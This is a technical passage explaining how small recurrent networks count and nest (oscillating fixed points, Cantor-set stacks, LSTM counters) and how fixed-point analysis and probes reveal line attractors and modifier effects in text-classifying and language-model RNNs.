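After three a's the distance is 0.343, and three b's restore it to 1. In general, the position after n a's and k b's is (-0.7)^(n-k), which returns to 1 exactly when k = n. During the b's, the output layer only needs a boundary at, say, 0.75. The network predicts an a if the position is above the boundary and another b if it is below.

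The minus sign makes the boundary easier to place. When one b is still due, the state is at -0.7, on the far side of the fixed point. The closest wrong state on the near side is 0.49, when two b's are still due, so the boundary can fall anywhere between 0.49 and 1. With +0.7 in place of -0.7, it would have to fit between 0.7 and 1.

In a trained network, the symbols a and b have separate fixed points. Wiles and colleagues show a network in which a's draw the state towards (0.44, 0.03) and b's drive it away from (0.05, 0.41). The largest eigenvalues at these points are -0.775 and -1.36. Their product is 1.05, so the expansion under the b's almost exactly undoes the contraction under the a's.

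One set of recurrent weights can contract for one symbol and expand for the other because an eigenvalue depends on the slope of the squashing function as well as on the weights, and the current symbol determines which part of the curve a unit operates on. At a fixed point x, the logistic function has a slope of x(1 - x), so a single unit with a connection of weight w to itself has the eigenvalue w x(1 - x). If w = -6, a symbol that puts the fixed point at 0.135 gives an eigenvalue of -0.7, which contracts, and a symbol that puts it at 0.39 gives -1.43, which expands. Wiles and Elman's network divided contraction and expansion between its two units, and each unit could respond clearly only while the network was reading one of the two symbols.

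Wiles and Elman wrote that one can't read the exact current count from the network's state, although once the b's have begun one can tell how many more should come. They compared this to a snapshot of a child on a swing, from which one can't tell how many swings came before. Their claim is too strong for the simplified version, where a distance of 0.343 can only mean three a's. But working that out requires knowing the eigenvalue and the starting point, and the state is in a different part of the space during the b's. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, point out that in such networks the state after aaa differs from the state after aaaaabb, although both leave three a's unmatched. An analyst looking for a single direction that rises with the count would therefore find nothing, even in a network that depends on the count at every b.

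The plots alone would be modest evidence for this mechanism, but Wiles and Elman also extended the network's range to n = 85 by making small changes to the recurrent weights by hand. This fits the mechanism, because if a slight mismatch between winding and unwinding limits the range, careful tuning should extend it.

### Why depth requires precision

After ten a's the state is 0.7^10, or 0.028, from the fixed point, and after eleven it is 0.020 away, a difference of only about 0.008. The oscillation helps a little by putting these two states on opposite sides of the fixed point, about 0.048 apart. The nearest state on the same side as n = 10 is the one for n = 12, which is 0.014 away. At n = 20 this same-side gap is 0.0004.

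Ten b's then multiply any error by 35, so an error of 0.01 after the tenth a grows to 0.35 by the end of the string. If the error lowers the final state, that state is 0.65, below the boundary at 0.75, and the network wrongly predicts another b. Since 0.7² is about a half, counting two levels deeper takes roughly twice the precision. A computer using 32-bit numbers can't distinguish values near 0.44 that are less than about 0.00000003 apart, and the state is that close to its fixed point after about 50 a's.

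An eigenvalue closer to -1 would keep the counts further apart. With -0.9, the distance after ten a's is still 0.35, but the closest wrong state on the near side is 0.81, which leaves less room for the boundary.

Rodriguez and Elman (1999), in *Watching the Transients*, likewise describe a network as a limited counter that loses information as its state approaches an attractor. Elman had also given limited precision as one reason his clause network lost track of depth after about three levels.

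Researchers disagree about how to describe such a network. Any noise prevents it from processing a^n b^n reliably for every n, and with finite precision it is strictly a finite automaton with a very large number of states. Wiles and colleagues accept this but think the automaton is the wrong description. They discuss a network that predicted correctly up to n = 49, which an automaton would need about 100 nodes to match, while the dynamical description needs only four eigenvectors and a matched pair of rates. The dynamical description also explains why networks can process strings longer than those they were trained on, which is a good reason to prefer it, though the network's range is still limited.

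### Two conditions on the fixed points

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman set out two conditions for a successful network in 1999. An earlier version appears in *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, with eigenvalues from four networks:

| Type of counter | Correct up to | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | n = 25 | -0.637 | -1.536 | 0.98 |
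| Oscillating | n = 16 | -0.710 | -1.455 | 1.03 |
| Monotonic | n = 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| Monotonic | n = 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |

A monotonic counter is roughly what Wiles and Elman had expected to find. Its state moves in one direction with each a and in another with each b, without crossing back and forth. (The network in the third row had no repelling point, so its eigenvalue for b comes from the point where the state changed least.)

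The first condition is that the largest eigenvalues for a and b should be reciprocals. Both oscillating networks meet this condition, but neither monotonic network comes close.

The second condition is that the fixed point for a should lie on the line along which the fixed point for b, a saddle, attracts states. If it does, the long jump from one region to the other at the first b is along this attracting line and quickly dies away, leaving only the small displacement along the repelling line that stores the count. If part of the jump were along the repelling line, the b's would magnify that part too, and it would swamp the count.

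Bodén and Blair tested both conditions on more networks, using second-order networks, in which the current symbol multiplies the previous state, so each symbol has its own recurrent weights. They trained 1,200 networks with two state units on strings up to n = 10, and about 150 handled all the training lengths at some point. About 80% of the successful networks oscillated. In a sample of 60 oscillating networks, the mean eigenvalues were -0.68 for a and -1.42 for b, and the mean product was 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The fixed point for a lay on the saddle's attracting line, to two decimal places.

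The sample contained only successful networks, so it links success to the two conditions but doesn't show how often failed networks also meet them. The two mismatched monotonic networks in the table provide only limited contrast.

Even a small departure of the product from 1 limits how high the network can count. If the product in the simplified version is 0.96 and each string starts at 1, the state ends at 0.66 after ten a's and ten b's, and at 0.48 after eighteen of each. The highest position at which the network must still predict a b is 0.47, so a single boundary could work only up to n = 18. After some extra training, Bodén and Blair's oscillating networks reached n = 18.9 on average and 29 at best. The average is probably this close to 18 partly by luck, because the real maps are curved and the product varies between networks.

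### Spirals

About 15% of the successful second-order networks used a different method. Their eigenvalues were complex numbers, so the state rotated around the fixed point as it moved in or out. Each *a* turned the state by about 60 degrees and shrank its distance from the fixed point by 3% on average. Each *b* turned it by almost the same angle in the opposite direction and increased the distance by 27%. The two fixed points were 0.05 apart, so the *b*'s unwound the spiral in nearly the same place.

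An SRN with two hidden units never found this solution. It uses the same recurrent matrix for every symbol, which Bodén and Blair think makes it impossible for the two maps to rotate in opposite directions. The paths therefore depend on the type of network as well as on the language, and two networks can solve the same counting task with paths of quite different shapes.

The spiral networks reached n = 12.6 on average, well short of the oscillating networks, perhaps partly because the spirals' two rates are far from reciprocal. The remaining networks, about 5%, were monotonic and generalised poorly, so Bodén and Blair left them out of the analysis.

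### Why training loses the solution

The networks in Wiles and Elman's experiment learned the solution and then lost it. Bodén, Wiles and colleagues investigated why in *Learning to predict a context-free language*, using SRNs with two hidden units. With the best settings, 60% of the networks learned all strings up to n = 12, compared with about 20% with average settings. The researchers saved about 200 successful sets of weights, which fell into eight groups. These groups were all mirror images or rearrangements of the oscillating solution.

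To fit many swings into a limited space, the eigenvalue for a has to be slightly above -1 and the eigenvalue for b slightly below it. A bifurcation occurs at exactly -1, where a unit's behaviour changes abruptly from swings that die out to swings that settle into a permanent cycle. The successful weights therefore sit close to a bifurcation, with one unit on each side of it.

Bodén and colleagues followed the weights through training and typically saw three phases:

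1. The weights moved smoothly towards the region where many oscillations are possible.
2. Near the bifurcation they began to fluctuate irregularly.
3. A large change in the weights threw the network out of the region.

The researchers then computed the error gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight. Near the bifurcation, the gradient varied wildly in size and direction. They concluded that any method relying on this gradient would have trouble with the task.

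Hill-climbing, which doesn't use gradients, did better. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles changed the weights at random and kept a change only if it improved the network's predictions on a set of test strings. This procedure learned the task stably and produced the network with a range of n = 49.

Success also depends on how far back in time training traces errors. Bodén and colleagues had much less success when they traced errors back five steps or fewer. They argue that an SRN trained as Elman trained his in 1990, without tracing errors back through earlier steps, should not be able to find the oscillating solution, so his clause network probably did not contain a counter of this kind. Its displaced clauses may be a different way to keep track of a few levels.

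### Balanced parentheses

In a^n b^n the count rises through the a's and then falls through the b's. In the language of balanced parentheses, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, it can rise and fall repeatedly, as in aabaabbb. The same can happen in English sentences when one embedded clause ends and another begins before the main verb.

One of the networks in *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* had learned a^n b^n without seeing any other strings, yet it correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb. For this to work in general, an oscillating network's fixed point for b must also lie on an attracting line through its fixed point for a, so that the count can cross between the two regions in both directions.

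Bodén and Blair trained 300 networks on balanced parentheses from small random weights, and none learned the language. They then started from networks that had already learned a^n b^n. With the best settings, 6 of 20 oscillating networks and 5 of 20 spiral networks learned balanced parentheses. Training first on the simpler language helped here, unlike in Rohde and Plaut's experiments with English-like sentences.

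On 100 new strings, ten oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and ten spiral networks only 52, even though a spiral seems better suited to this language. A spiral network's state after aa is almost the same as after aaaabb, and the state doesn't have to cross from one region to another. Bodén and Blair acknowledge that the result conflicts with what the shape of the paths would suggest.

The related language a^n b^n c^n requires two counts at once. Wiles and colleagues describe networks that, during the b's, count down along one direction to predict the first c and count up along another to predict the last c. The eigenvalues match in pairs, as they do for a^n b^n, and the networks extend their method easily to the new language. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, would need a more powerful memory to process it, because it has used up its stack by the time it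 reaches the c's.

### When order matters as well as number

Agreement requires more than counting. After "boys who girl who dogs", a network that stored only a count of the subjects still lacking verbs could predict three verbs but not whether each is singular or plural. The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so the corresponding formal languages consist of palindromes, strings whose second half mirrors the first. For example, if capitals mark the second half, abb must continue with BBA.

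Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, trained networks with five hidden units on a simple version of this task. Every string had the form a^n b^m B^m A^n, so the network had to store the number of a's while it counted the b's up and down. No network learned all 68 possible training strings. The best network made one error on each of 28 strings, mostly at the same few points. But it also succeeded on strings much longer than those in training, up to nine a's and nine b's, although no training string combined nine a's with more than three b's.

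The network kept the number of a's as a slight displacement of its path. The researchers had expected it to copy the number to a separate unit and hold it there, but they found no such unit. After the last B, the states clustered by how many a's had begun the string, and the A's then expanded these small differences. Elman's clauses were displaced in a similar way, but here the prediction of the string's end depends on the displacement.

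Rodriguez and Wiles describe this as a set of counters that affect one another, not a stack. Their language also does not require the network to store order, because the a's always come before the b's and two numbers describe the whole first half. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) reports further cases in which networks copied and stored counts, including one in which the network developed something like an explicit store.

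### A stack inside one number

A single number can store a whole stack, including the order of its contents. The method comes from Siegelmann and Sontag, who used it to prove that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can carry out any computation. Let s be 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The network pushes s onto the stack, and later removes it, as follows:

push: z → z/4 + (2s + 1)/4

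pop: z → 4z - (2s + 1)

The top item is plural if z is above 0.5 and singular if it is below. For the sentence about the boys, the girl and the dogs, the stack changes like this:

| Word | Operation | z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 |
| boys | push 1 | 0.75 |
| girl | push 0 | 0.4375 |
| dogs | push 1 | 0.859 |
| chase | read plural, pop | 0.4375 |
| sees | read singular, pop | 0.75 |
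| hear | read plural, pop | 0 |

The possible values of z form a Cantor set, a fractal in which every cluster of points contains smaller copies of the whole. The top item on the stack determines which large cluster z falls in, the next item determines which smaller cluster inside it, and so on. Like the counter, this code needs more precision at each level. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) estimates that a 32-bit number can hold about 15 items.

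An untrained network in effect already pushes every symbol, but it never pops one. The two contracting maps in the section on controls, h/3 and h/3 + 2/3, also arrange histories as a Cantor set, with the most recent symbol at the top. Popping requires an expansion that accurately reverses the contraction, and training has to supply it. A fractal plot is therefore evidence that a network has learned nesting only if some symbols also return the network to earlier states.

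*Dynamical Insight into Structure in Connectionist Models* (Tabor, 2009) describes a network that learned both halves. Tabor trained it by hill-climbing on every sentence of up to nine words from a small nested language, with at most two levels of centre embedding. After training, it was almost perfect on sentences of 10 to 15 words with up to four levels. Early in training, its maps did not contract at all. Later they did, but parts of the fractal that should have been separate overlapped. As the overlap moved to smaller scales, the network handled more deeply nested sentences.

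Tabor used the smallest number of hidden units he knew to be enough, kept the connections he knew to be unnecessary at zero, and used the grammar's true probabilities as training targets. The result shows that a network can learn a fractal stack under these favourable conditions, but not that an ordinary SRN would learn one from a corpus of sentences.

### Counting by addition

An LSTM can count in a much simpler way. If its input and forget gates are at 1 and the candidate value is 1 for each a and -1 for each b, the cell holds the count, which can grow without limit. Weiss and colleagues point out that a GRU can't do this. Its new activation is a weighted average of the old one and a candidate between -1 and 1, so the GRU, like an SRN, has to fit all its counts into a limited range. A network with ReLU units, like an LSTM, has no upper limit, and it can count with the difference between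 two units.

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to judge whether a string belongs to a^n b^n. After training on strings up to n = 100, the LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, but the GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39. On 1,000 test strings with n up to about 200, many with slightly wrong counts, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

A plot of the LSTM's cell shows the counting dimension rising steadily through the a's and falling through the b's, even for n = 1000, a string that the network misclassifies. The network makes this error because its steps are slightly inaccurate. If a cell adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, it is off by a whole count after 100 of each. This error grows in proportion to n, whereas the precision required by the oscillating counter grows exponentially. So one can identify the mechanism correctly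 from a plot and still be wrong about whether the network classifies the string correctly.

Counting alone doesn't keep track of order. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports that an LSTM with a single hidden unit learned balanced parentheses perfectly and generalised far beyond its training strings. But the LSTMs, GRUs and SRNs all failed when two types of bracket had to nest correctly, which allows ([]) but not ([)]. This task is similar to matching singular and plural subjects to their verbs.

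Human sentences rarely nest more than a few levels deep, and limiting the depth makes the memory problem much smaller. With two types of bracket and at most three levels, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, which four on/off units can tell apart. With ten levels there are 2,047, and eleven units are enough. Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network can handle k types of bracket to a depth of m with a number of hidden units that grows only as m log k. Their proof establishes that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them.

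### Does training find the exact solution?

Most studies train a network on strings up to some length and call it a success if it handles longer ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) objects that networks stop generalising at an arbitrary point, which researchers often leave unexplained, and that some tests are too short to reveal it. One test of LSTMs on balanced parentheses went up only to length 100. The first objection doesn't apply to the small oscillating networks, because the mismatch in their eigenvalues at least roughly explains where they stop generalising.

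*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained by gradient descent with a much simpler reference network for each language. The table gives the results for a^n b^n without any penalty on large weights. Lower scores mean better prediction.

| Network | Encoding length of the weights | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 274 | 1,532.33 | 2.94 |
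| Trained by gradient descent | 5,524 | 1,529.48 | 2.94 |

The trained network scored slightly better than the reference on the training strings, so a procedure that selects networks only by training score would choose it over the reference, even with a perfect search of the weights. Bodén and colleagues had blamed the irregular gradient near the solution, but in this case a different network has a lower training loss.

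Penalizing the total size of the weights, a common remedy, did not help. The penalty reduced that total slightly below the reference network's, but the encoding length rose to 5,854. On a^n b^n c^n, the network trained with this penalty predicted the test strings slightly worse than the reference network, scoring 2.96 against 2.94.

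## Networks that classify real text

The counting networks had so few hidden units that researchers could plot their states directly. A network that reads restaurant reviews can have hundreds of hidden units and a vocabulary of 90,000 words, and each word has its own map, which makes too many maps to study one at a time. Researchers usually first study how such a network behaves when it receives no word, then treat each word as a disturbance to that behaviour.

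### Searching for fixed points

To find a network's attractors, one can often just run it until it settles. This misses the saddles, and a saddle often decides which attractor a state will reach. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, instead search for states at which the network moves as slowly as possible. For a network that reads words, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ |h - F(h, 0)|²

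where F(h, 0) is the state that follows h when the input vector contains only zeros. At a fixed point q is 0, and everywhere else it is positive. The search has four steps:

1. Run ordinary texts through the trained network and pick hundreds or thousands of the resulting states as starting points.
2. From each one, change h (and leave the weights alone) so that q falls, until it stops falling.
3. Keep the solutions where q is below a tiny threshold, such as 0.00000001.
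4. Linearise the network at each solution and compute the eigenvalues.

Under the map F(h) = tanh(2h) from the first section, a unit that starts at 0.1 settles near 0.96. A search that moves downhill on q from the same point ends at the repelling fixed point, 0. The search reaches 0.96 only from starting points above about 0.44, so it has to be run from many starting points.

Some searches end at a slow point, where q is small but not 0. Linearising is still useful there if the network's drift is small compared with the effect of the deviation under study, and the deviation is small enough that the map's curvature can be ignored.

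Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs, which makes eight possible memories. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used a saddle to switch between two memories, they increased the strength of a pulse in small steps. The path came closer to the saddle with each step and then crossed to the other memory.

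### A line that records sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this search to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, SRNs and update gate RNNs, which have a single gate, on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The network classifies a text only at its end, when the output weights turn the final hidden state into a score.

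The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. The states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more dimensions, so the low-dimensional geometry came from training.

The search found about 500 fixed points along a single curve, roughly aligned with the output weights. At each point, deviations in most directions faded quickly, but the eigenvalue along the curve was almost 1. This is a line attractor, in which the state falls onto the line and stays where it lands until an informative word moves it.

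To measure how long the network remembers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues converted each eigenvalue λ into a time constant,

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which is the number of words after which a deviation has shrunk to 37% of its size. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By its end, the slowest direction would still hold 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17%.

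In the linearised network, each word adds its own push, and the pushes fade at the rate λ:

position on the line after T words ≈ Σ_t λ^(T-t) v(word t)

v measures how far a word moves the state along the slow direction. At fixed points all along the line, it was positive for words like "amazing", negative for words like "horrible" and close to 0 for neutral words. The researchers had sorted the words with a separate classifier that only counts words, so the labels didn't depend on the network. Because λ is so close to 1, the state's position is nearly the sum of the words' v values, and word order hardly affects it.

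Over a single word, the linearised LSTM's next state differed from the full LSTM's by about 10% of the length of the full LSTM's state. This is weak evidence of a close match, because if the state moves only a little at each word, a rule that predicts no movement would also have a small error. Over a whole review, the errors accumulated, the two paths drifted apart, and the linearised network classified much less accurately than the LSTM. However, a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so adding up evidence is enough for most of the task.

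The test accuracies point the same way. The first column is a bag-of-words model, which gives every word a fixed weight and ignores order.

| Dataset | Bag of words | SRN | Update gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The bag-of-words model beat every network on IMDB. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp. Nearly all the networks had a line attractor, though the SRN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

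### "Not" and "extremely"

Adding up the sentiment of individual words gives the wrong result for "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, and the GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. The gated networks therefore used some information about word order, but the SRN did not, since shuffling left its accuracy unchanged.

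To see how a network might do this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a GRU on an artificial language. Its ordinary words have values from -2 ("awful") to 2 ("awesome"). "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the values of the next four. The network had to give the running total after every word. Applying these rules to a short review, with a value of 0 for every neutral word, gives:

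| Word | Value | Plain sum | Correct total | Effect on the words to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| service | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| not | | 0 | 0 | reverses the next four |
| good | 1 | 1 | -1 | reverses the next three |
| the | 0 | 1 | -1 | reverses the next two |
| food | 0 | 1 | -1 | reverses the next one |
| was | 0 | 1 | -1 | none |
| extremely | | 1 | -1 | doubles the next one |
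| bad | -1 | 0 | -3 | none |

The plain sum is 0, which would make a clearly negative review neutral. The trained network stored the total as a position on a line attractor, as before. "Not" and "extremely" pushed the state off the line for as long as their effect lasted, which was four words for "not" and one for "extremely". Because the network's maps are nonlinear, the same word can move the state in different directions depending on where the state is. "Good" moved the state towards the positive end when it was on the line, but towards the negative end when "not" had pushed it off.

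The GRU trained on real Yelp reviews worked in a similar way. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had large effects, as did some less obvious words, such as "worst" and "poisoning". After "not" or "extremely", the state left the line and returned over the next five to ten steps.

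Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance among the states that followed such modifiers. In the plane they span, states after negating words lay on one side and states after intensifying words on the other. Deflections along the two directions faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. "Zero" and "five" deflected the state only along the faster-fading direction, which suits phrases like "zero stars", where the modified word comes next.

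None of this appears on a plot of the first two principal components. The researchers found the deflections only because they looked for changes in how the network responded to words. An analyst with only the usual plot would have concluded that the GRU just adds up its inputs.

They then tested whether the network needed these directions. When they removed the part of the hidden state in the plane of modifiers after every word, modifiers lost their effect, but the network still added up positive and negative words. In a smaller test, they removed this part from the starting state only, because training had placed that state where it strengthened the effect of a review's first words. The GRU got 68 fewer test reviews right, a drop of 0.17 percentage points, while removing two random directions had no such effect.

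Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model by adding 400 modifier words whose effects fade over time. The model's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. This supports their account better than the one-step error of the linearised LSTM does, because the extended model performs the whole task by itself. However, it could reach similar accuracy to the GRU by classifying different reviews correctly, so the result wouldn't be enough to establish their account without the removal experiment.

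### The shape follows the labels

With two labels, the network needs to track only one number. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) reports that when gated networks have more labels, the line becomes a shape with more dimensions.

A network that sorts news articles into N topics needs N - 1 numbers to track the evidence, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the topics' scores. With three topics, for example, scores of 3, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 3, so two numbers are enough. The fixed points of the three-topic networks filled a triangle with one topic at each corner, and a word like "football" pushed the state towards the corner for sport. With four topics the shape was a tetrahedron. Aitken and colleagues checked the rule on artificial languages with up to ten classes, where N - 1 dimensions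 held more than 95% of the variance.

The networks used a plane to represent star ratings, although ordered ratings might be expected to lie along a single line from one star to five. One direction in the plane roughly matched whether a word was good or bad, and the other how strong it was. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several repetitions of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. The rule for unordered topics, N - 1 dimensions for N classes, already gives a plane for three ratings. The result for five ratings is more informative because the rule would give four dimensions, but two accounted for over 98% of the variance.

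When a text can have several labels at once, the total evidence matters as well as the differences in evidence between labels. Networks that labeled comments separately for admiration and approval had to keep two independent scores. In an artificial version of the task, the fixed points formed a square with a corner for each combination of yes and no. On the real comments, the researchers had to balance the four combinations in the training data to get a good match to this square.

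Aitken and colleagues could predict the dimension for topics and ratings without looking at a network. They counted how often each word occurred in texts of each class, then used singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, to find how many dimensions were needed to represent the counts. The number matched that of the trained networks. The low dimension is largely a property of the labels and of which words go with them, and one can calculate it even after scrambling the words in every sentence. Training settings also matter, since a strong penalty on large weights can reduce the dimension.

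### Sentences that end in separate regions

Requests to a voice assistant are shorter than reviews, whose evidence is spread over many words. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) studied the task of working out what a user wants from such a request. They used SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests divided almost equally among seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book.

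Every path began at the same state, with all activations at 0, and moved outwards as the network read the words. The path for "Play twenties on Groove Shark" ended in one region and the path for a question about the weather in another. The final states formed seven compact clusters, at roughly equal distances from the start, and each cluster lay almost exactly in the direction of the output weights for its intent. An accurate network must have some separation between clusters, because the output layer can only tell intents apart if their final states differ in the right directions, but the clusters don't have to be compact.

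The N - 1 rule predicts six dimensions for seven intents. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, a 2026 extension of this work, measures dimension as the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. It reports four for a GRU and an SRN and five for an LSTM, all with 20 hidden units. The number changed with layer sizes, often with no loss of accuracy.

The fixed points were a bigger surprise. One might expect an attractor for each intent, but the searches found fewer:

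| Network | Attractors | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, 10 hidden units | 5 | 16 |
| SRN, 16 hidden units | 4 | 9 |
| GRU, 10 hidden units | 5 | 7 |
| GRU, 16 hidden units | 3 | 4 |

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues searched from more than 25,000 starting states, so they probably did not miss many fixed points. A likely explanation is that a short request ends before the state has time to settle. The network's answer depends on where the path is at the last word, which need not be an attractor. A path can therefore reliably reach the region for an intent even if that region has no fixed point.

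The 2026 study also tested a GRU with 64 hidden units on ATIS, a set of 5,871 requests for flight information, almost three-quarters of which have the intent "flight". The study used the 16 intents that appear in both the training and test data. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but the rare intents did much worse. The study traces these failures to two separate requirements that were not always met. An intent's sentences must end in a region of their own, and the output weights must point towards that region. In the table, F1 combines the share of an intent's sentences that the network found with the share of its guesses of that intent that were right. Separation runs from -1 to 1 and is negative when sentences lie closer to another intent's region. Alignment is the cosine between the output weights and the centre of the intent's region.

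| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | -0.13 | 0.91 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The hidden-state paths for flight-number requests ended close together, but the output weights for that intent pointed in a different direction, so the network misclassified most of these requests. Aircraft requests were poorly grouped, although their output weights pointed the right way. Meal requests had both problems. A single accuracy figure would not show these differences, and a plot of the paths alone would not explain the errors on flight-number requests.

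The quantity intent doesn't fit the scheme. It had good separation and alignment but a poor F1, because the network found all three test examples but also gave the label to about five other sentences. Test counts are generally small, and the perfect F1 for another intent, flight time, rests on one sentence. The two conditions are a reasonable way to look for the source of an error, but these data can't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

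Nine components explained 95% of the variance on ATIS, whereas the rule predicts 15. Part of this difference may arise because about 71% of the test examples are flight requests, so the directions that separate the rare intents add little variance.

### What adding up leaves out

All these tasks ask for a label at the end of a text, which a network can largely work out by adding up the evidence from individual words. The networks could discard almost everything else about a sentence. "Dogs chase boys" and "boys chase dogs" contain the same words, so a plain sum gives them the same total, and a sentiment network can treat them alike without harm. A network that predicts the next word can't ignore such differences, because it has to track which noun the coming verb agrees with. Aitken and colleagues write that pure integration cannot solve language modelling or translation, though they think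 it may be one component of how networks do so.

These paths have few dimensions because there are few labels, so they give no reason to expect that a network represents syntax in a few dimensions too. If anything, the results on modifiers are a reason to doubt it, since even in a sentiment network the one clear effect of word order lay outside the leading components.

That effect is also only a rough stand-in for syntax. In "The waiter who did not smile was excellent", the word "not" belongs to the relative clause and does not affect the meaning of "excellent". With the time constants from the Yelp network, about half of the deflection caused by "not" would remain three words later at "excellent", so the network would partly reverse the praise. The words in between might cut the effect short, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured the fading with blank padding after the modifier, so their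 measurements cannot show whether the end of a clause matters.

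## Nested agreement in language models: decoding and changing the state

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. The recurrent language models in the main studies of agreement have 1,300 hidden units, so a plot of a few components can easily miss the relevant information. A plot also can't show whether the network uses the differences that appear on it.

Suppose an SRN's states after singular and plural subjects differ along a direction d. This difference can affect the next prediction only through the output weights, and later predictions only through the recurrent matrix U. If every word's output weights are at right angles to d and U d = 0, the difference affects no predictions, even though it is just as visible in a plot of the states.

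A probe, or diagnostic classifier, helps with the problem of missed information. It is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from the hidden state while the network's own weights stay frozen. For grammatical number, a linear probe computes

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function and training chooses w and b. The probe combines all the hidden units, so nobody has to pick an axis, and its accuracy on new sentences measures how well it can recover the property from the state.

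A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes an LSTM that read Basque text in both directions and had to restore missing suffixes. Even when it chose the wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the information it needed from its state. Either the network failed to use this information, or the probes, which had two hidden layers, computed something the network had not. Testing whether the network uses the information requires intervening on its state.

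### Two ways to work out a sum

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used probes to compare two explanations of how a network handles nesting. The networks read bracketed sums such as (10 - (5 + 3)) one symbol at a time and had to give the value at the end. Brackets nest as clauses do, but each bracketed expression has an exact value, so one can work out what a given method would hold in memory after every symbol.

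A recursive method works out each bracket separately. When a new bracket opens, it sets the current value aside on a stack and starts again from 0. A cumulative method keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It doesn't need to store earlier values, but it has to remember which sign applies inside and outside each open bracket. For (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), the two methods give:

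| Symbols read | Recursive: current value | Recursive: set aside | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | | 5 |
| - ((2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| - 3 | -1 | 5 | 6 |
| ) + 7 | 6 | 5 | -1 |
| )) | -1 | | -1 |

Both methods end at -1, so the network's final answer can't show which one it follows. The values along the way can.

Hupkes and her co-authors trained 20 GRUs and 20 SRNs, each with 15 hidden units, on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also handled other lengths, up to nine numbers, and their error grew slowly with length. The researchers first plotted the activations of the best GRU. Two units changed sharply whenever the sign that applied to the next number flipped, but the output layer barely used one of them.

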